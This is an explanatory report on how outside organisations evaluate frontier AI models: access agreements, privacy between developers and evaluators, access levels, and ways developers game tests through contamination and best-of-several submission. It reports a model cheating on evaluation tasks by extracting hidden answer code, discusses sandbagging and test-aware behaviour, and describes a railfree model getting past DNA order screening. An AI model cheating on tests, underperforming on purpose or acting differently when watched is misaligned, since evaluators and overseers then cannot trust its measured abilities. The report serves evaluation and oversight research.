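# Rules of engagement for third-party AI model evaluations: access terms and protecting test methods from gaming

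## What is a third-party evaluation, and what does each side want to keep secret?

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation outside the company that built it. Most of these tests are of frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. An evaluator might test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it hides its intentions from the people supervising it. The company that trains and offers the model is called the developer, or the provider in EU law. The third-party evaluator may be a non-profit, a business or a government body. Before testing begins, the two normally sign an access agreement, a contract that sets what the evaluator may see, do and publish, and what the developer may do with the evaluator's material.

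The phrase "rules of engagement" comes from computer security, where organisations hire outsiders to simulate attacks on their systems. *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the rules as "detailed guidelines and constraints" on such a test. The parties set them beforehand, and the testers need no further permission to act within them. Rules of this kind restrain only the testers, but those for evaluating an AI model must also restrain its developer, because a developer that knows the questions can sometimes raise the model's score without making it any safer.

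### The evaluators, and why developers' own tests are not enough

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, and assesses whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. TIME reported that its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing such tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations going back to March 2023. METR did twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three were of Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could evaluate alone because their developers publish them for anyone to download.

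Other evaluators specialise. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model pursues aims that it conceals, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology. Irregular works on cyberattacks. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, builds tools for examining how models behave. The UK government has the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US government has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

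Developers test their own models and know them better than any outsider can, but they are not independent. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points to conflicts of interest, including over which risks a company chooses to examine. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as a protection against self-confirmation. Companies have also not always kept to their own rules. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a different reason for using outside evaluators. The company cannot publish everything that bears on its safety decisions, because some of it would help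 malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and has them report their conclusions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes three uses of an outside assessor. The assessor can check the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the method, run its own tests, or provide expertise that the developer lacks. Only an assessor that runs its own tests has much to keep secret from the developer.

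The AI Security Institute considers the science of evaluation too young for anyone to declare a model safe based on it. Huo's (2026) *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* also reported doubts about the evaluators' independence. Payment arrangements vary. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. METR refuses payment but accepts free access. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

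### An engagement from start to finish

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. The case is a fair example of how an ordinary pre-release engagement runs.

The two sides begin by agreeing which risks the evaluator will examine. OpenAI lets the outside team use its own methods to arrive at a claim about a particular ability. For GPT-5, in 2025, the subjects included scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. The AI Security Institute does as much as it can before it gets access to the model, because there is little time afterwards. Its staff design and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of results, in advance. Its lightest round of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A full round, in which experts attack the model by hand, can take several weeks.

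METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep the other side's information confidential. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, which define confidential information broadly. The definition includes the outputs of unreleased models, any work the evaluator produced by using them, and the terms of the agreement itself.

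After the contract is signed, the developer gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. The evaluator usually gets this access through an API, an interface for sending prompts to the model on the developer's computers and receiving replies, rather than getting a copy of the file. METR could use the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual trained refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

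Anthropic provides much the same. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received ten business days of API access, scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to its questions and an interview with a staff member. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team far deeper, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI has started a pilot that appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

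METR then ran its test items, which are the prompts, tasks and answer keys (the correct solutions used for marking) that make up an evaluation. Its main suite of software tasks measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR could not reliably measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol because it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it left out the cheating runs.

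METR regarded none of these numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An outside evaluator may therefore rely on the company's own figures when its own test doesn't produce robust results.

METR wrote the report, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.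 Anthropic published that text in its system card, the document a developer issues with a new model.

Readers of a published result need to know which version of the model the evaluator had and what the evaluator set out to test. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the system card appeared, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early". Publication can also obscure a test's purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that external testing was consistent with the company's own finding that the model remains far from replacing its researchers. In its summary for the same card, METR (2026) says that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's might mistake METR's work for a compliance check.

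### The mutual privacy problem

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes what each side has reason to hide. The developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model, and the paper estimates that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Architecture and training methods come next, since a competitor could use them to get the same performance from less computing power. Training data may be expensive, private or open to a copyright claim. Details of the safeguards would help people get around them. A developer may also want to be vague about which version it has submitted, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best.

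Evaluators also protect information about unreleased models. METR (2026) uses six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer's name. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes. Staff also learn not to confirm that METR has no access to a model, since a few such denials would reveal by elimination which models it does have. The AI Security Institute has similar arrangements, with codenames for companies and individual tests. Developers still withhold a good deal from publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

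The evaluator wants to keep its test items and methods secret. If the items reach a model's training data, a good score may show only that the model has seen the answers. If the developer knows what the evaluator measures, it can raise the model's score without improving anything else. A serious test of whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack may also contain dangerous knowledge that nobody should circulate.

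Ordinary API testing protects the developer's secrets but exposes the evaluator's. The weights never leave the developer's computers, but the evaluator has to send every question there, and the developer can keep it in its logs, the stored records of what users sent and what the model replied. The evaluator can keep the answer key private by marking the replies on its own machines. But many evaluators have a language model do the marking with a written rubric, and if they use the tested company's own model, the company receives the rubric too. Agents can also expose test material, because whatever an agent reads while working on a task passes through the API. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden source code with the expected answer, that code went to OpenAI's servers.

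A developer can promise not to keep an evaluator's prompts, which is called zero data retention. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had provided this to evaluators "where needed", and the AI Security Institute has asked for non-logging guarantees. Bucknall and colleagues thought it unclear whether an evaluator could verify that the promise was kept. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, kept their fully private questions away from commercial APIs rather than rely on such a promise. They tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set, accepting that it might leak.

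Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict formally. Let P(D) be the information the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and R(E) the information the evaluator needs from the developer. A privacy problem exists if the two sets overlap, that is, if P(D) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅. Training data, for example, belongs to both. Let P(E) be the information the evaluator wants to keep from the developer, and R(D) the information the developer needs from the evaluator. The problem is mutual if P(E) and R(D) also overlap.

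R(D) contains information the evaluator minds revealing, even when the developer is honest and has no need to read the test, because "information" here includes assurances. The developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling a dangerous model securely. The simplest way to find out is to watch what the evaluator does, which exposes the test items.

In ordinary API testing, the division comes out roughly as follows, if the result is to be worth anything.

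| | Must reveal | Can usually withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | The model's replies; which version is running and whether its safeguards are on; enough about its abilities and internal test results for the evaluator to interpret the findings | Weights, architecture, training methods and training data; plans for other products |
| **Evaluator** | Every prompt it sends; evidence of good security and of staying within the agreed limits; its findings, with enough of the method to make them credible | Answer keys and marking rules, if it marks on its own machines; items it does not run; sensitive knowledge of how a real attacker would proceed |

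Some of these disclosures carry little risk. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a developer could give each version of a model an arbitrary serial number, so that an evaluator could check that the version it tested is the one on sale without learning how it works. Other disclosures are harder, and not everyone agrees that the evaluator should hide its methods at all. After an early audit by METR, then part of an organisation called ARC, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour had they known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that a developer can pass on that knowledge by giving the evaluator more access and information, without seeing the test. The evaluator may then waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew, which they think is acceptable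 for the sake of independence.

An evaluator may not be able to get such terms. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described safety testing as resting on voluntary cooperation by the companies, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can decline. Bucknall and colleagues expected this to produce agreements that guard the developer's secrets closely but give the evaluator minimal access and no firm guarantee that its own secrets will be protected. They also saw the opposite risk, that a badly drafted law forcing developers to open their systems could endanger the model weights.

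## How much access can an evaluator get, and what does each level reveal?

An evaluator who tests a model remotely needs three things from the developer: use of the model, information about it, and time. A developer may provide plenty of one and little of another. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sorted what an evaluator can receive under each heading and combined the results into three Access Levels, to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary.

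### Using the model

With no special access, an evaluator tests the product that everyone else uses, after its release. This adds no security risk for the developer. But filters and trained refusals can hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for a sound conclusion. Anything dangerous the evaluator finds is also already available to the public.

Black-box access means sending prompts and reading replies without seeing the model's inner workings. Charnock and colleagues say that before a release it can also include earlier checkpoints, the raw chain of thought, and a "helpful-only" version with no trained refusals, such as the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol that METR tested. They also include permission to switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and replies for harmful content.

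Grey-box access lets an evaluator see part of the model's calculation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses those to pick a token. An evaluator with grey-box access can see the scores or probabilities, change how the model picks, and see how the classifiers rated a prompt. The evaluator may also see some of the model's activations, which are the numbers its internal layers produce. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses.

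The probabilities are useful because sampling often misses rare answers. Suppose a model has a 0.001 probability of giving the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37), but one with access to the model's probabilities can read the 0.001 directly. This works less well for long answers, because the evaluator can calculate the probability of one exact wording, but a correct answer may have thousands of wordings.

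White-box access lets the evaluator read and alter all the model's activations and use gradients, which show how a small change in the model's internal numbers would change its output. The evaluator can also define a mathematical goal and fine-tune the model toward it. The evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights for any of this. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer such tools through an API and keep the weights on its own servers.

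*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same names but sorts some kinds of access differently. It puts the chain of thought under grey-box access. It puts helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in a fourth category, "outside-the-box", with training data, source code and company documents. An evaluator can have outside-the-box access alongside any of the other kinds. METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore a mixture of grey-box and outside-the-box access under this scheme, but black-box access under the other. Because the labels vary, readers need a list of what an evaluator received to know what it could do. SecureBio publishes this list for each evaluation and commits to saying when its access was insufficient.

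### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues describe four kinds of information a developer could give an evaluator. The first is about training data, and could range from a list of excluded topics to a detailed breakdown of the datasets. The second is about deployment, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) or the design of the software that turns the model into an agent. The third is about safeguards, and could range from an outline to the exact thresholds at which a filter blocks a request. The fourth is about the developer's own test results. The developer could give as little as an assurance, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Full reports and transcripts would let an evaluator judge whether the developer had tested properly, including whether it had tested the model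 only with its safeguards on.

Outside evaluators have often had little time. In 2025, they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer evaluation may delay the release. The developer can avoid the delay by giving the evaluator an earlier checkpoint, but the model may then change before release, as could have happened with the early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that METR examined.

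More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities needs fewer runs and therefore less time. But extra documents are of little use without time to read them, and they cannot replace access to the model's internals if the aim is to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

### The Access Levels and the EU Code

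The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the developers that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but does not specify how deep the access should be. Under the Code, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match one Access Level to each of these three standards, and the levels are cumulative.

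| | Use of the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and the option to turn classifiers off | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt; assurances about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| **AL2** | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, probabilities and classifier responses | Adds tool configurations and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
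| **AL3** | Adds all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards the evaluator's own goal, and direct use of the classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

AL1 might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk, and AL2 might suit a model with significantly greater abilities than the previous one. AL3 is for a very large jump in ability, especially if the decision to release depends on the result.

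The Code defines best practice as what developers generally accept, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice beyond that. How the access levels map to these terms therefore depends on what companies had publicly done by January 2026. AL2 counts as the state of the art because companies had already offered fine-tuning, probabilities and control over sampling in some form. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the British and American government institutes several versions of their classifiers, with details of the design. AL3 goes beyond the state of the art because Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

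This is the paper's interpretation of the Code. The paper acknowledges that other readings are possible and warns that following best practice may not be enough to comply. Its lowest access level includes the Code's 20 days, and in that respect went beyond what companies were doing. What the Code can oblige a developer to do is a separate legal question.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report by the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the labels AL1 to AL3 but moves the raw chain of thought and the system prompt from AL1 to AL2. An access agreement that promised only "AL1 access" could therefore lead to a dispute over whether the evaluator should get them.

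Brundage and colleagues also define a scale with a confusingly similar name, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about the whole company as well as the model. An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months, relies mainly on API access and costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 audit takes months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and requires grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, and could notice if the company had reported only the favourable ones. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026.

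### One dangerous biology question, level by level

Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders so that nobody can simply buy the genes of a dangerous virus. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of whether a model could help someone get past this screening. In the test, an agent designs genetic sequences to evade the screening software.

**With access only to the public version**, an evaluator who gets a refusal learns that some safeguard blocked that wording of the request, but not whether the model could have done the task or whether another wording would have worked. Refusals can also be inconsistent. When SecureBio tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the knowledge, or a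 safeguard may have withheld part of the answer. A high score is the most informative result because it shows that users can get this help now, despite the safeguards.

**Black-box access with the safeguards off (AL1).** The safeguarded launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the screening task. The railfree version, which has the safeguards off, set a new record on the task and found a way past a commercial screening algorithm in the large majority of attempts. An evaluator with access only to the safeguarded version might have reported a false negative, missing a dangerous ability that the model has.

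If a railfree model (one meant to have its refusal training removed) still refuses, the evaluator learns mainly that some of that training remains. A low score from this model is better evidence of inability than a low score from the public version, but the evaluator may have prompted it badly or run out of time. The model may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Its chain of thought can reveal this if the model writes down what it is doing.

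A high score at this level shows what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards, and reading more into it can produce a false positive. The method the railfree model found was already known and would be inconvenient to carry out. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. But when SecureBio's scientists worked with the railfree version by hand, they found that it still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

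With **grey-box access (AL2)**, the evaluator can try to remove a refusal by fine-tuning, so a refusal need not end the test. A low score is more convincing if it stays low after fine-tuning on related tasks and if the model assigned very low probabilities to the right answers. A high score after fine-tuning may mean that the training drew out an ability the model already had, or that it taught the model something new. In the second case, the evaluator has partly created the danger it reports. Training a weaker model on the same examples would help distinguish the two. The distinction matters less if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, because a customer could do the same.

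**White-box access (AL3).** The evaluator can alter the model's activations to suppress a refusal and see what it does instead. After a low score, the evaluator can also look for internal signs of sandbagging that don't appear in the chain of thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a related check by Anthropic on its own models, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the readouts linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of which way the awareness pushed the model's behaviour, or how far. An evaluator who found the same thing behind a low score on a biology test would have reason to doubt the score, but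 would not know the true one.

A low score with white-box access is the strongest evidence available that a model cannot do the task, but it isn't proof. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model may be capable of worse behaviour than an evaluation finds. White-box methods also produce false positives, because a model with heavily altered internals may behave in ways that no real user would encounter.

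Information from the developer helps at every level of access. For example, a low score on a virology test is easier to believe if the developer removed virology papers from the training data and can show how well the filter worked.

### What evaluators had in 2026

SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. Those six weekdays were less than a third of the period in the EU Code. The results were clear on factual knowledge but less conclusive on agentic tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio again had several checkpoints and no content filter, as well as the railfree version. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

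METR did not list fine-tuning, probabilities or activations as part of its access to Claude Mythos 5.1, so its use of the model was at AL1. It had access for ten business days, half the time AL1 calls for.

Evaluators' access to models' reasoning expanded quickly. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that evaluators rarely, if ever, saw a model's chain of thought. In February METR began the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The four companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, so METR could learn a lot about the companies without deep access to the models.

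An evaluator may also get worse access than it was promised. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have set very low limits on requests, updated a model during an evaluation, and switched to a weaker or compressed version when their servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluator. A low score on the biology test could then come from a different model than the one named in the report.

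Testing a finished model cannot reveal some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, and that much depends on how the company monitors it and responds to problems. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is moving towards work inside companies, but even full white-box access to the final checkpoint would not address the problem it describes. The employee-like access that Anthropic began giving METR in October is meant to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know.

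### Objections to deeper access

Developers worry about theft, leaks and demands on staff time. Hurel and colleagues examined theft and leaks with 39 experts, including people from frontier AI companies, in a project that Google supported. They rated each type of access as a high, medium or low risk for a series of threats. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

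Hurel and colleagues rated permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, with a high risk of tampering, bypassed safety measures, harmful use, and access that continues after the work should have ended. They rated permission to read the internals as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary prompting was among the safest types overall, but they still gave it a medium rating for theft because a competitor can train a copy on a model's replies. OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this in 2025 through its API. Giving an evaluator black-box access adds little to that risk if thousands of customers can already send prompts.

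The two papers come closest to disagreeing about fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues count it as a change to the model's internals, the riskiest kind of access, while Charnock and colleagues say that AL2, which includes it, is unlikely to create significant security risks. The risk depends on how the access is arranged. If the evaluator fine-tunes an isolated copy, as Hurel and colleagues recommend, tampering cannot reach the developer's customers, but someone could still steal the copy, which may by then be more dangerous than the original.

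There is little evidence of harm from evaluations themselves. Hurel and colleagues describe some of the threats as hypothetical and their ratings as indicative, and most of their real cases come from outside evaluations. The closest case is Meta's LLaMA, which was leaked in full, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent after Meta distributed it to approved researchers in February 2023. The leak is a good reason not to send out copies of the weights, but it is weak evidence about the risk of white-box tools on a developer's own servers. The risk of sharing output probabilities is better documented, because researchers have used them to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture. An evaluator could still do this even if a contract forbade it.

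Leaks can also happen without theft, since an evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues borrow a remedy from company mergers, the "clean team", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. They also suggest dividing an audit so that different people examine different parts.

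To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues propose standard terms, which would shorten negotiations, and a single staff member to coordinate each evaluation. Neither prevents a long evaluation from delaying a release. They also argue that because companies already volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks. This argument is weak, because a company may welcome a one-week test and still lose more than it gains from a white-box one.

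For security, Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, physical security keys, screening of the evaluator's staff, and computing environments that block data exports. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards, report breaches, and tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours. Most of these measures would be somewhat inconvenient for the evaluator but have few other drawbacks for them.

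Two of their other proposals would be worse for the evaluator because both could expose its test items. They recommend logging and reviewing the evaluator's sessions to prevent theft, and they want the developer to review patterns in the evaluator's queries to stop anyone from reconstructing how the model works. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers also has to upload the training examples. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

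## How can a developer that knows the test beat it?

Evaluation gaming means improving a test result without improving the property the test should measure. A developer can do it by training the model on the test, submitting whichever version of the model happened to score best, or filtering the evaluator's prompts. The model can also learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them, with or without the developer's help.

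A developer needs the test items only if it wants the model to memorise the answers. To choose between versions of the model, it needs to know how each one scored. To filter prompts, it needs a way to tell the evaluator's requests from everyone else's. To train the model on similar questions, it only needs to know the test method. A model can also learn to recognise a style of test without seeing the particular test it will face.

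None of this has to be deliberate. Test questions get into training data because developers collect text from the web, and every developer has to pick one version to release. Accidental distortion misleads readers as much as planned distortion, and a promise not to cheat won't prevent it.

### Training on the test

If a model has memorised the answers to a fraction f of a test's questions and gets the rest right at its true success rate, p, its expected score is f + (1 − f)p. Memorisation therefore raises its score by f(1 − p), which is larger for weaker models. Memorising a fifth of the answers raises the score of a model with a true rate of 50% to 60%, but adds only one point for a model at 95%. The formula assumes that the memorised questions are of average difficulty.

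*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions get into training data. Developers copy public code repositories that contain a benchmark's files. Blog posts and teaching materials reproduce the questions with worked solutions. Question-and-answer collections used to teach a model to follow instructions may include material that closely resembles a benchmark. Developers may also add the questions on purpose to climb a leaderboard. A private safety test isn't on the web, so the most likely source of a leak is the developer's logs of the evaluation.

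Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, ran an early check for memorisation in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They tested whether models had memorised parts of GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. For the comparison to work, the new set had to be as hard as the old one. Given five problems, one of them new, annotators picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes.

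Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Scores fell for almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of it.

Zhang and colleagues thought the leading models had probably learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. This is consistent with the formula above, in which a model that can already solve 95% of the problems gains almost nothing from memorising them. A small gap between scores on old and new questions is therefore weak evidence that the training data was clean.

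For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored close to those trained on none, but scores jumped at around 100 copies. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, and no model solved more than 0.04% of the altered problems. Training for longer on fresh text also weakened the effect.

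These models had at most 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, so they were tiny compared with a frontier model. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a frontier model may need far fewer than 100 copies.

More recent models have clearly seen some public tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models on 20 benchmarks. Base models have gone through only the first and broadest stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including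 a typo in the original, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. This adjustment probably overstates how much the leak helped, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still be marked correct, and ERNIE had answered about 86% of those correctly. If the leaked questions were no harder than the rest, the leak added about five points to the GSM8K score, rather than the 74 that the adjustment suggests. The five-point estimate is also uncertain, since ERNIE may have memorised some questions without reciting them in full.

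The recitations also don't show that anyone at Baidu intended to cheat. A model that writes out a test in its original order was probably trained on the test file, but a developer can pick up that file by accident when copying a public repository.

Many tests of AI agents check the agent's work against hidden rules that the instructions never mention, and these rules can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify any vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list the task's instructions, gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. When the model was solving tasks normally, an AI judge found apparent hidden rules in its output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for an earlier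 model, Kimi K3. Some of these may be lucky guesses or errors by the judge, but four correct vocal ranges are hard to explain that way.

A developer that has never seen the questions can still train on similar ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which training on masked or altered test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean data on the same subject. This is compatible with the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, who trained on the original questions and tested on altered ones. A developer can therefore delete every exact copy of a test from its training data and still get an inflated score.

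Training a model on questions similar to a test's is gaming when the gain doesn't extend beyond the test. It isn't gaming if training on biology makes the model better at biology and its score on a biology test rises as a result. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared models on 89 familiar programming tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the familiar tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Overfitting to the familiar tasks would produce this pattern, though the altered tasks may also have been harder.

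### Submitting the best of several versions

A developer close to a release usually has several candidate versions of the same model, and it can inflate its result by testing them all, submitting the top scorer and reporting that score. Suppose it has ten versions, each with a true success rate of 50% on a 100-question test. The standard error of a score, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The best of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the developer can expect to report about 57.7%, although no version is better than the others.

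With 27 versions, the best one scores about 60% on average. A longer test reduces the problem. On 1,000 questions, the best of ten versions scores about 52.4% on average.

The developer can get the scores from an evaluator that agrees to test several versions. It can also produce them itself if it has a copy of the test or knows the method well enough to imitate it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by scores calculated from the votes. The study covered about 2 million comparisons between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

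Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many versions in private and then publish only the score of the one they released. In a sample from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They counted ten from Google and none from academic labs.

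To see how much a company could gain, researchers submitted the same model twice. The identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers' simulations are less helpful because their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, although testing more versions should increase the gain.

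Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this, saying that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and shrank to zero as new votes came in. It added that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.

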